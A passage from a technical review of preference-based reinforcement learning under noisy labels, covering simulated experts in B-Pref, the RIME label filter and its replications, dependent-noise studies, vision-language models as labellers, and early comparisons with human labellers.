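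The Bradley–Terry expert contradicted the true reward in only 2.7 percent of comparisons in the set of 7,140 and 2.9 percent in the set of 52,326. The rate is probably so low because whole trajectories, from random to skilled, usually differ a lot in return. But when the answers contained these errors, adding data seemed to make the policy worse, even though the error rate hardly changed.

EPIC distance measures how far a learned reward is from the true one, ignoring scale and other differences that can't change the best policy. In the feeding task, the reward learned from the Bradley–Terry expert was closer to the true reward than the one learned from the oracle on the recorded behaviour (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the behaviour that arose in policy training (0.164 against 0.130). A held-out test set consists of the recorded kind of behaviour, so it can't reveal the larger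 error on behaviour from policy training.

These differences are small, and there were only three runs. Even an oracle's answers often led to bad policies on these tasks. The results are good evidence that errors can make an unreliable reward worse, but they don't show that an error rate of 3 percent would spoil an otherwise reliable reward.

### Rewards that cannot train a second agent

When reward learning alternates with policy training, the final policy can be good even if the learned reward is poor, because the policy has trained on many versions of the reward and each version only had to improve on the policy's behaviour at the time. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing the final reward and training new agents on it from scratch.

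The researchers' main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The expert gave 2,000 answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, so some were wrong. They varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of questions, up to a total of eight million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each total, they learned the reward ten times and trained five new agents on each learned reward. When the original agents practised more, they earned higher true returns, but the new agents earned lower ones.

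The likely reason is that with eight million steps of practice, most of the clips the expert compared showed good running, whereas with one million they covered good and bad running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good running guides a policy poorly early in its training. A result from Tien and colleagues fits this explanation. Their recordings of HalfCheetah ranged from random to skilled movement, and the reward they fitted to 52,326 comparisons correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward above the weaker policy trained on the learned reward.

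In a grid world with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues found that individual reward models sometimes assigned very high rewards to places the original agent had rarely visited. Some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. When the rewards from five models were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the original. In a smaller grid, longer training didn't harm the new agents, so the problem depends on the task.

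The original agent's return can therefore understate how much wrong answers have damaged the reward. McKinney and colleagues didn't vary the expert's error rate, so their study can't show how much damage the return fails to reflect.

### The six experts of B-Pref

Lee and colleagues designed *B-Pref* in 2021 to test algorithms against several human faults under equal conditions. Its labelling program receives two clips and their true rewards, and goes through four steps:

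1. If the returns of both clips are below a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the two returns differ by less than a tie threshold, it calls the clips equal and records y = 0.5.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry model with rationality β. For this it multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(H − t), where H is the length of the clip, so a γ below 1 gives later steps more weight.
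4. It reverses the preference with probability ε.

Each expert differs from the oracle in one setting.

| Expert | Changed setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always picks the higher return |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten at random |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs of poor clips |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls close pairs equal |
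| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The thresholds for the Skip and Equal experts are both 10 percent of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip, so they rise as the policy improves. If a policy earns a reward of 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a clip of 50 steps earns 30 on average and the threshold is 3. The Skip expert discards a pair if both clips earn less than 3, and the Equal expert declares a tie if their rewards differ by less than 3. For the Myopic expert, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 percent of the weight.

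The Stochastic expert's error rate depends on the gap in return between the two clips. The same setting can therefore produce many errors in one task and few in another, because tasks differ in the scale of the reward and in how similar the clips are.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their new version of the method of Christiano and colleagues, on four tasks. Two were walking tasks, one with the two-legged walker and one with a four-legged robot (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object to a target. The budgets were up to 2,000 comparisons for the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm tasks. They ran each case ten times and reported the mean of the middle half of the results, using the return for the walking tasks and the success rate for the arm tasks.

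PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tasks, especially with the arm. Both algorithms worked fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal experts, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic experts. Lee and colleagues put the Myopic expert in neither group. Other researchers mostly remember the result for the Mistake expert. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, cites it as evidence that only 10 percent noise can lead to poor performance.

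An error rate of 10 percent over 500 comparisons produces about 50 wrong answers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which uses the same two error-prone experts, points out that the Mistake expert errs even on easy comparisons, so no reward function can account for all of its answers. Errors on easy pairs also distort the fit most.

### Why ties and skips can beat perfect answers

On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, the Skip and Equal experts led to better policies than the oracle, even though they withhold information and the oracle is always right. Lee and colleagues don't test why, but the loss function suggests a reason.

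Suppose two clips differ in return by 0.2. At β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the better clip a probability of 0.55. An oracle always picks the better clip, so its label is 1, and the loss keeps falling as the reward model's predicted gap grows. The reward model can therefore learn a large difference between two clips that are almost equally good. A tie gives a label of 0.5, which is much closer to 0.55. This label doesn't show which clip is slightly better, but it does indicate that the gap is small, which the oracle's label does not.

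Skipping probably helps in a different way, by keeping misleading comparisons out of the reward model's training data. Early in training, both clips may show the robot struggling on the ground. An oracle still picks the one with the slightly higher return, and the reward model may learn from this that some incidental leg movement is good.

The experiments on query selection also suggest that ties are useful. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs on Quadruped. The best methods chose pairs for which several reward models' predictions differed or one model's prediction was most uncertain. Choosing pairs to cover the recorded behaviour evenly was slower than choosing them at random and no better. When the Equal expert answered 2,000 questions, the uncertainty-based methods received more ties than the others and still achieved higher returns. With an oracle, asking more of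 the questions early or late in training did not improve results much.

Searching for uncertain pairs may be less useful when the expert errs on close calls, because many uncertain pairs are close. The expert would then make more mistakes, though each would do less harm than a mistake on an obvious pair. This is a conjecture, because Lee and colleagues compared the selection methods only using simulated experts who give no wrong answers.

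They also tried label smoothing, a standard way to make a model less sensitive to wrong labels, which replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. With the Mistake expert and 500 comparisons on the walker, the gain over five runs was marginal. This might be expected, because when the model correctly predicts a gap of 4, smoothing reduces the slope of the loss after a wrong answer only from 0.98 to 0.93. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers by adjusting the predicted probability instead of the label, which would reduce the slope to 0.24. Other methods look for the wrong labels and remove or correct them.

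*B-Pref*'s results are for algorithms from 2021, and later ones learn more from the same number of correct answers. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports a normalized return of 1.10 on Quadruped for several newer methods with 500 oracle answers, about twice PEBBLE's 0.56. Sensitivity to wrong answers has persisted, however. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that some comparison methods lost up to 73 percent of their performance on particular datasets when the error rate rose from zero to 20 percent.

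### Aircraft tasks that tolerated more errors

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) found much less sensitivity. In its simulator, a jet had to turn onto another aircraft's path and follow it, chase an aircraft that flew erratically, or approach a runway. Each attempt lasted at most 25 steps of about a second. After every attempt, the simulated expert compared the whole trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones, and the program updated the reward model. Training ended after 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories.

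The researchers tested neural networks and reward trees. A reward tree sorts the moments of a flight into groups using simple rules, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and gives every moment in a group the same reward. They measured how much performance was lost by using the learned reward instead of the true one, as a percentage of the gap between the true reward and random behaviour. With error-free answers, the median network lost 1 percent in the landing task and did slightly better than the true reward in the chase. The median tree lost 5 percent in landing and 4 percent in the chase.

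They then made the expert less rational until it erred at a chosen rate, and ran each case five times. In all three tasks, the error rate could rise to about 20 percent before performance dropped significantly. Both kinds of reward model also performed well when the expert gave too little weight to the early part of a flight. Using only a quarter of the comparisons caused no major drop in performance either. The networks remained better in most cases, but their lead tended to shrink as the answers became worse or fewer.

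### Possible reasons for the difference

These studies differ in many ways, and none of them tested the differences one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences from their designs.

The aircraft study and *B-Pref* both collected the expert's answers during training rather than beforehand, so timing can't explain why the aircraft tasks tolerated errors better than *B-Pref*'s tasks. Timing could explain part of the contrast with the fixed datasets of Tien and colleagues, but their policies were still poor when they added fresh comparisons over 50 rounds.

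The total number of comparisons doesn't explain the pattern either. The aircraft study used 1,000, about as many as *B-Pref* used for its walking robots and far fewer than the largest dataset of Tien and colleagues. How often the expert judges the same behaviour may matter more. With 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories, each trajectory appears in ten comparisons on average, so several correct answers can outweigh a wrong one. On Quadruped, 1,000 comparisons involve 2,000 clips with 100,000 steps in total, while the robot records roughly 300,000 steps by the last round of questions. Each step therefore appears in about 0.33 comparisons on average, and answers about similar clips have to make up for a mistake.

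Repetition can't solve every problem, however. In the largest dataset of Tien and colleagues, each trajectory appeared in 323 comparisons, and the reward models still learned to reward spinning. The aircraft study had an advantage in its inputs, 30 features that the researchers chose with aerospace engineers. Many are already absolute errors, such as the angle between the upward axes of the two aircraft, so a model is less likely to confuse a signed distance with an absolute one. In the following task, the true reward is just a weighted sum of three features. A model can still pick up irrelevant features, and the one reward tree the researchers examined in detail did so, apparently without harm.

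The kind of error explains only part of the difference. The expert in the aircraft study followed the Bradley–Terry model, so most of its wrong answers concerned flights of nearly equal quality. Such errors at a rate of 20 percent can do less harm than random reversals at 10 percent, but the Stochastic expert in *B-Pref* also erred on close pairs, and policies often did poorly with it. The error rates may also not be comparable. Bewley and colleagues set theirs using a separate collection of varied flights. The agent's flights become more alike as it improves, so the share of wrong answers during training may have been higher than the rate they had set.

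Another plausible reason is that the agents choose actions differently. PEBBLE's agent learns estimates of future reward, and Lee and colleagues note that its learning algorithm works poorly when the reward changes. Wrong answers can therefore affect its behaviour through both the reward model and these estimates. The aircraft agent learns no such estimates. It plans ten steps ahead using the current reward and a model of flight that the researchers trained in advance and then left unchanged. Its good behaviour can't be left over from an earlier version of the reward, so its results are closer to those of the test that McKinney and colleagues recommend.

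The choice of outcome measure probably explains little. Suppose a policy trained on the true reward earns 900, a random policy earns 100 and a policy trained on the learned reward earns 700. The normalized return is 0.78 (700/900) and the share of the gap lost is 0.25 (200/800), so both measures show a moderate loss. The way of summarizing runs could matter more. Bewley and colleagues report medians of five runs, which can look good even when two runs fail. They also show the spread, which was sometimes very large for the networks.

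The repeated comparisons, the well-chosen features and the planning agent therefore look like the best explanations. All three can be absent when people teach a robot a new task, so the 20 percent tolerated in the aircraft tasks is not a safe general limit.

### What a known true reward reveals and hides

When researchers know the true reward, they can count the wrong answers exactly and change one fault while keeping everything else the same. They can also find out whether a bad policy comes from the learned reward or from the policy's training, as Tien and colleagues did by scoring a better policy with the learned reward.

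A simulated expert is usually easier to learn from than a person because it judges by a sum of rewards over time, which is the form the reward model assumes. In McKinney and colleagues' study, even the expert's errors came from the formula that the model was fitting. An expert who judges by another standard, such as how much better the robot could have done, would expose weaknesses that these experiments can't detect.

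*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) names three differences between its oracle's labels and realistic human ones: the form of the answers, the small number people can give, and noise. Its experiments vary only the noise. Performance declined gradually as noise increased, which the paper takes as some reason to expect the methods to work with people. The effects of different faults may also accumulate. *B-Pref* tests the faults separately, whereas *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every comparison and finds that the resulting reward models differ substantially from those trained on an oracle's answers.

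The true reward may be a poor description of what people want, as with the walker that reached the maximum score on one leg. If an expert preferred a slower walk on two legs to a faster one on one leg, *B-Pref* would count that answer as a mistake.

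## Tests of methods that filter or correct labels

Once a reward model predicts an obvious pair correctly, a wrong label on that pair produces a large loss. A learner can therefore remove or reverse labels with a large loss. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, does both, and later work on wrong labels in simulated robotics often uses it as a baseline.

### How RIME sorts the labels

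Suppose the expert has chosen clip A, and the current reward model gives this answer a probability of p. RIME computes −ln p, which is the label's cross-entropy loss, and compares it with two thresholds:

1. If the loss is below the lower threshold, the program keeps the label.
2. If the loss is above the upper threshold, the program reverses the label. Cheng and colleagues set this threshold at 6.9, so a reversal requires p to be below 0.001.
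3. If the loss lies between the thresholds, the program leaves the label out.

The reward model then trains on the kept and reversed labels. The program repeats the sorting during training, so a label it left out early can return later.

A probability of 0.001 corresponds to a predicted gap of 6.9 in the wrong direction, so the upper threshold is conservative as long as the model's predictions are sound.

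The lower threshold moves during training. It is based on a theorem that if the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the loss on every wrong label is at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)). With ρ = 0.3, for example, the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 0.74. Every wrong label then has a probability of at most 0.26 and a loss of at least 1.35, so any threshold between 0.3 and 1.35 separates the correct labels from the wrong ones. The two ranges of loss overlap once ρ exceeds 0.69, which happens as soon as the model gives the wrong clip the higher probability in a single pair. This is hard to avoid early in training.

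RIME allows for this by adding some tolerance:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β·s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last round, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. β, which in this formula is not the rationality, falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter starts lenient and becomes stricter. With 30 percent uniform errors, the walker earned a return of 741 with this moving threshold and no more than 468 with any of five fixed thresholds.

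On the walker, the threshold settled at 0.97, which lets through every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.38. A wrong label therefore passes whenever the predicted gap is below about 0.5. This does little harm if errors are uniform, because errors on close pairs distort the fit least. It does more harm if the expert errs mostly on pairs with a small predicted gap.

### The warm start

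The sorting depends on the reward model's predictions, which are close to random before training. If the program sorts badly at first, the model trains on the wrong labels and the next sorting is bad too. RIME includes a warm start meant to avoid this. During PEBBLE's first phase, it trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward that the agent practises with, so that the model has learned something about the robot's movements before the expert's first answer. When the agent switches to the learned reward, RIME also keeps the agent's estimates of future reward, which PEBBLE resets, and this reduces the drop in performance.

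The novelty reward contains no information about what the expert wants, so there is no reason to expect the warm start alone to identify wrong labels. Cheng and colleagues tested the warm start and sorting separately and together, with 30 percent of the labels wrong. On the walker, PEBBLE scored 431, compared with 483 when only the warm start was added, 457 with only sorting and 741 with both. Sorting mattered more on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The success rate there was 22 percent for PEBBLE, 26 percent with only the warm start, 65 percent with only sorting and 80 percent with both. All of these results are averages over five runs, and the standard deviations for the walker were 139 to 190.

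### Results by error rate

The main experiments covered three locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with uniform errors at five rates up to 30 percent. Averaged over the five rates, RIME's return was 838 on Walker and PEBBLE's was 692. On Quadruped, the returns were 416 for RIME and 209 for PEBBLE, and on HalfCheetah they were about the same (602 and 605). But the experiments with error rates of 20 percent or more used at least twice as many comparisons as those with lower rates, which hides part of the errors' effect. The next table shows returns for Walker and Quadruped, and success rates for the arm tasks, with the number of comparisons held fixed.

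| Task | Comparisons | Method | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Walker | 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button press | 10,000 | RIME | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Button press | 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | RIME | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |
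| Hammer | 20,000 | PEBBLE | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% |

RIME did much better than PEBBLE when 20 percent of the labels were wrong. At 30 percent, it was no longer better on Quadruped and did worse than PEBBLE on the hammer task. Doubling the number of comparisons at 30 percent raised RIME's results to 741 on the walker, 301 on Quadruped and 80 percent on the button task. With the same increase, PEBBLE reached only 431, 165 and 22 percent on those tasks. Filtering thus helps the learner make better use of extra comparisons but does not remove the need for them.

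At higher error rates, even many more answers did not make up for the errors. With 45 percent errors, RIME's walker scored 164 with 1,000 comparisons and 313 with 10,000, compared with 959 with an oracle. This is consistent with the mathematics. If errors are uniform and 45 percent of the answers are wrong, a learner needs about a hundred times as many answers to tell two close clips apart.

RIME also did well with *B-Pref*'s short-sighted expert. The walker earned 952 with RIME and 763 with PEBBLE. Sorting the labels is unlikely to be the main reason, because a well-fitted model predicts the labels that a consistent bias produces, so they pass the filter. The warm start may have helped, but Cheng and colleagues did not test RIME's parts separately with this expert.

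### A trial with five students

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students from unrelated subjects to teach a one-legged robot, the Hopper, to do backflips. The students knew nothing about robotics, and the researchers told them only the goal. For each student, the researchers trained one agent with RIME and another with PEBBLE at the same time, using 100 comparisons in batches of ten. They shuffled the pairs from both agents so the students didn't know which algorithm's behaviour they were judging. The labelling took about five minutes.

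Nearly 40 percent of the students' answers contradicted experts' hand-written reward for backflips. The agents trained with RIME still clearly outperformed those trained with PEBBLE, and the RIME agents performed consecutive backflips.

This is a surprisingly good result for so many errors and so few answers. In the simulations, with 40 percent uniform errors and 1,000 comparisons, RIME's walker earned about half as much reward as it did with an oracle. The backflip may be easier to learn. The students may also have erred mainly on close pairs, or judged the backflips by a sensible standard that differs from the handwritten reward. Cheng and colleagues report only the overall error rate, which can't distinguish these explanations. The trial is good evidence that the method can work with non-experts, but five people and one task are too few to show how well it usually works.

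### Other ways to handle wrong labels

A learner can also keep all the labels and use a loss function that limits their effect. Cheng and colleagues tried several such losses with PEBBLE when 30 percent of the labels were wrong. One was the mean absolute error, which uses the absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability p. Its slope with respect to the predicted gap is proportional to p(1 − p) and has the same size for a right answer and a wrong one. When the model correctly predicts a gap of 4, one correct answer therefore balances one error, whereas it takes 55 with the cross-entropy loss. However, correct answers on obvious pairs also have little effect. With the mean absolute error, success on the button task rose from 22 to 71 percent, but the walker's score rose only from 431 to 453. Truncating the cross-entropy loss so that it can't exceed about 2.1 gave 36 percent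 on the button task and 548 on the walker. Label smoothing had almost no effect on either task.

A simpler filter came closer to RIME. It drops the labels with the largest loss, gradually increasing the share it drops to a maximum of 30 percent. It reached 572 on the walker, 295 on Quadruped (RIME had 301) and 74 percent on the button task (RIME had 80). However, it had an advantage because its maximum matched the true error rate, which would be unknown with a real expert.

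A model that selects its own training labels can also reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training three reward models with different starting points, arranged in a circle. Each model selects the 60 percent of labels in a batch on which its loss is smallest, and the next model trains on them. In the hammer task with 40 percent errors, about 80 percent of the selected labels were correct, up from 60 percent before selection. This implies that the selection kept about four fifths of the correct labels and three tenths of the wrong ones. It also led to better policies than training each model on its own selection.

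TREND's best results also depend on demonstrations. The agent starts by imitating one to three recordings of an expert doing the task, and continues to imitate them while it learns from comparisons. When 40 percent of the labels on the button task were wrong, PEBBLE failed completely. Exchanging labels between the models raised the success rate to about 40 percent, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90 percent. Huang and colleagues gave the same demonstrations to PEBBLE and RIME, and both still did worse than TREND, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the result. However, an expert who provides a demonstration gives the learner much more than a comparison.

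Other methods change what the reward model assumes about the labels. Bukharin and colleagues add a separate hidden offset to each pair's difference in return and assume that most offsets are zero. A zero offset gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, while a large one can account for a wrong label without changing the reward. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several reward models and weights them according to the trajectory, so that conflicting labels need not be averaged into one reward. Heo and colleagues (2024) proposed mixing corrupted preferences, and the method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns how much to trust each expert.

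### Errors that depend on the clips

Most of these methods had their main tests with uniform errors. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das tested RIME with errors that depend on what the clips contain. Their simulated expert first picks the clip with the higher return, then reverses some answers by one of these rules:

- Similarity errors become more likely as the two trajectories become more alike. The researchers measured this either by the distance between the recorded states and actions or by the distance between compressed versions of them, which a neural network produces.
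- Magnitude errors depend on the difference in the average size of certain features. For the walking and running robots, these are the forces at the joints, since forceful movements can look unstable to a person. For the arm, the feature is how far its tip moves.
- Margin errors fall on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the closest returns. At an error rate of 20 percent, the expert reverses every answer in the closest fifth of the pairs.
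- Combined errors use a weighted score of the predicted closeness and either similarity or magnitude, and the expert reverses the answers with the highest scores.
- Adversarial errors fall on the pairs where the wrong answer agrees best with the current model's prediction, which makes them the least likely to be caught by RIME.

Margin errors are an unusual model of human mistakes. They depend on the reward model's predictions, which an expert can't see. Also, someone who finds two clips hard to tell apart would guess right about half the time, while the simulated expert gets all of these comparisons wrong. Adversarial errors are even more artificial because they also require access to the true reward.

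The researchers tested error rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, with five runs in each case. They used 1,000 comparisons for Walker and HalfCheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped, the same numbers used in RIME's original tests at high error rates. The table gives RIME's final return and the standard deviation across runs.

| Type of error | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% |
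|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 ± 99 | 120 ± 104 | 652 ± 84 | 309 ± 102 |
| Similarity (raw distance) | 777 ± 139 | 360 ± 166 | 585 ± 81 | 270 ± 161 |
| Similarity (compressed) | 884 ± 163 | 94 ± 90 | 601 ± 66 | 212 ± 107 |
| Magnitude | 905 ± 98 | 271 ± 221 | 642 ± 65 | 114 ± 68 |
| Margin | 918 ± 65 | 113 ± 125 | 550 ± 222 | 2 ± 5 |
| Raw distance and margin | 762 ± 134 | 170 ± 170 | 562 ± 89 | 0.04 ± 0.08 |
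| Magnitude and margin | 728 ± 98 | 90 ± 64 | 522 ± 197 | 79 ± 73 |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. For example, with 10 percent errors on the walker, the return was 71 lower with similarity errors based on raw distance than with uniform errors, but the standard error of that difference is about 76. The collapse on HalfCheetah is much clearer. With 40 percent errors, the return was 309 when errors were uniform, but 0.04, with almost no variation between runs, when they were based on both raw distance and margin.

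Similarity errors sometimes did less harm than uniform ones. On the walker task, when Li and colleagues measured similarity by raw distance, the return at a 30 percent error rate was 517 with similarity errors and 363 with uniform errors. At 40 percent, the returns were 360 and 120. They suggest that a wrong answer does less harm when trajectories are similar because their rewards are similar too, which agrees with the mathematics of close pairs. But in their three robot arm tasks, the same errors led to lower returns than uniform errors in 10 of 12 cases. On the hammer task with 10 percent errors, the return was 1,378 with similarity errors and 4,058 with uniform errors. One plausible reason is that a tiny difference in movement can decide whether the arm hits its target in these tasks, so two similar clips can have very different values.

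Magnitude errors often did less harm than uniform errors in the arm tasks. At a 40 percent error rate on the button task, RIME scored 2,907 with magnitude errors and 1,238 with uniform ones. The researchers suspect that RIME can detect magnitude errors more easily because they follow a simple pattern. On HalfCheetah, however, magnitude errors did more harm than uniform errors at the 40 percent rate.

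The effect of dependent errors varied greatly between tasks. Each task had 32 cases, covering eight kinds of dependent error at four error rates. The return was lower with dependent errors than with uniform errors in 11 of these cases on Walker, 30 on HalfCheetah and 24 on Quadruped. On Walker, even the adversarial errors, which are designed to evade RIME, did less harm than uniform errors at every rate.

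These counts are less precise than they look, because at each error rate all eight kinds are compared with the same five uniform runs. If those runs happened to score high, all eight kinds would look worse. On Quadruped at 10 percent, where all eight did worse, the uniform result was 575 ± 270. For the combination of magnitude and margin, the researchers tried several weights in each case and reported results for the one they call the optimum. If they chose the weight that did the most damage, this kind would look more harmful than it would with a weight fixed in advance.

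### When filtering makes learning worse

Li and colleagues ran the same tests with PEBBLE and two other algorithms that don't filter labels. RUNE has the agent explore where several reward models disagree, and SURF adds training pairs that the reward model itself has labeled. They report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94 percent of cases on HalfCheetah, 63 percent on Walker and 56 percent on Quadruped.

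Their tables of final returns give lower shares, perhaps because the researchers judged the whole course of training instead. Excluding adversarial errors, which the other algorithms didn't face, at least one other algorithm had a higher mean than RIME in 26 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah (81 percent), 16 on Walker (50 percent) and 9 on Quadruped (28 percent). If the four algorithms were equally good, each would miss first place in 75 percent of cases, so by this count RIME had no advantage on HalfCheetah, some on Walker and a large one on Quadruped.

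PEBBLE is the fairest comparison for RIME because RIME is PEBBLE with filtering and a warm start. PEBBLE's mean return was higher than RIME's in 19 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah, 11 on Walker and 4 on Quadruped. PEBBLE's largest lead was on HalfCheetah with the combination of raw distance and margin at 40 percent errors, where its return was 280 ± 206 and RIME's was zero.

RIME's sorting rule suggests how this can happen. Margin errors fall on pairs with a small predicted gap, so they produce a small loss and pass the filter. Training on them makes the model more likely to favour the wrong clip. Correct labels on similar pairs may then contradict the model's predictions, and RIME discards or reverses them. PEBBLE can also learn from the wrong labels, but it never discards the correct ones. This is an inference from the algorithm's design, since the study doesn't report which labels RIME removed.

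SURF usually did worst, probably because it labels more pairs with a reward model trained on wrong answers. RUNE tended to be the most stable of the four on HalfCheetah.

The two research groups also disagree about RIME with plain uniform errors. With 30 percent errors and 1,000 comparisons on the walker, Cheng and colleagues report returns of 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE, whereas Li and colleagues report 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. At 40 percent, RIME's return was 498 in the original study and 120 in the later one. The difference between RIME's two returns at 30 percent is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some detail of the set-up probably matters, and Cheng and colleagues found RIME sensitive to the tolerance in its lower threshold. On Quadruped, both groups found RIME clearly better than PEBBLE at 30 percent errors.

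### Vision-language models as experts

A vision-language model can replace the human expert and label far more pairs. Its errors also give researchers wrong labels that nobody designed. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters). They showed the model two images, asked it to describe them and their differences, and then asked which was closer to the goal. They left out pairs for which the model reported no clear difference.

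The two tasks were CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, and a football task, in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with uniform errors at the same rates. Higher returns are better, and in CartPole the best are close to zero.

| Task | Model size | Wrong labels | Return with model's labels | Return with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
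| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The agent learned CartPole even though 46 percent of the smallest model's labels were wrong, but it failed completely with uniform errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning equally far right. The agent could therefore still learn from the labels that an upright pole is better than a fallen one.

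Training on labels from any of the models failed on the football task, as did training on labels with uniform errors at the same rates. Similar images again caused many mistakes, but the models also missed important details. In one example, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and gave the wrong answer. Mistakes on obvious pairs like this one are much more harmful than mistakes on similar images.

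The researchers had only enough computing power for one run with each of the two larger models. Their finding that the smallest model led to faster learning is therefore weak evidence, and so is the apparent advantage of uniform errors at 7 percent in CartPole.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash, which mislabelled 36.4 percent of pairs in a task where an arm opens a drawer. Training directly on these labels gave a success rate of about 20 percent. Adding one demonstration raised this to about 40 percent, and TREND reached about 90 percent. On the hammer and button tasks, where up to half of the labels were wrong, even TREND performed poorly. At that rate, the labels may contain too little information about the goal for filtering to help.

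### Why an error rate alone does not predict the damage

Two experts with the same error rate can give the learner very different information. Suppose each judges 900 pairs of nearly equal clips and 100 pairs in which the better clip is obvious. One expert guesses on the close pairs and gets every obvious pair right, so about 450 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of 45 percent. The other has the same error rate but is equally likely to err on every pair, and so gets only about 55 of the obvious pairs right. This expert has nearly a one in five chance of getting no more of the obvious pairs right than wrong.

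An expert who guesses on close pairs teaches the learner that the clips are about equal, which is nearly true, but one who always chooses the worse clip teaches it the opposite of the true order. The margin errors in the study by Li and colleagues always favor the worse clip, and the reward model determines which pairs count as close. Early in training, that model can predict similar returns for a stumbling run and a good one, so margin errors can include mistakes about clips that differ a lot in quality.

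The damage from wrong labels also depends on the learner. With the same labels on HalfCheetah, RIME earned no reward and PEBBLE earned 280, because RIME's filter is designed for errors that contradict the model.

If the type of error an expert tends to make is known, training can give less weight to the pairs the expert is likely to mislabel. Li and colleagues tried this for similarity errors on the walker. When they knew both the type of error and its rate, they trained only on the share of pairs least likely to be mislabeled, and this consistently beat RIME alone. When they didn't know the rate, they used the half least likely to be mislabeled, which helped at error rates of 30 and 40 percent. In practice, the type of error would also be unknown.

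*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single error rate ε in the formula for q with a separate flip probability for each pair of language-model answers. The method predicts this probability from the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the difference in their estimated rewards. A pair with a predicted flip probability of 50 percent has no effect on training, and above 50 percent the method treats the label as reversed. The researchers flipped 40 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared answers, according to similar features. A model with about a billion parameters trained this way then ranked 71 percent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 52 percent for ordinary DPO and 48 percent for the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumes one error rate for all pairs. The test favours the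 method because the artificial flips follow the same kind of formula that it fits, although the researchers made the task harder by letting it use only the answers' lengths. Without added flips, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than that of the next best method, but the model's answers won about as often as those from ordinary DPO.

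## Experiments with human labellers

Human comparisons usually train an agent slightly less well than comparisons from a simulated expert, or oracle, but sometimes they train it better. Christiano and colleagues found both outcomes in 2017 when they tested the two on the same tasks. In most of their eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were as useful as 350 to 700 oracle comparisons. In the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as 3,300 from the oracle.

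People did better in two tasks, Ant and Enduro. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to learn to move. The labellers had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, apparently a useful intermediate goal. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance. The labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent played better than one trained on the game's own score. In the game Q*bert, however, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

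These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle's results are averages of three or five. One of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks, and contractors labelled the others. The researchers also removed a penalty for large joint forces from the robots' rewards, because people can't see those forces in a video and even a careful labeller would have contradicted a reward that included the penalty.

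### Mistakes and different aims in Atari games

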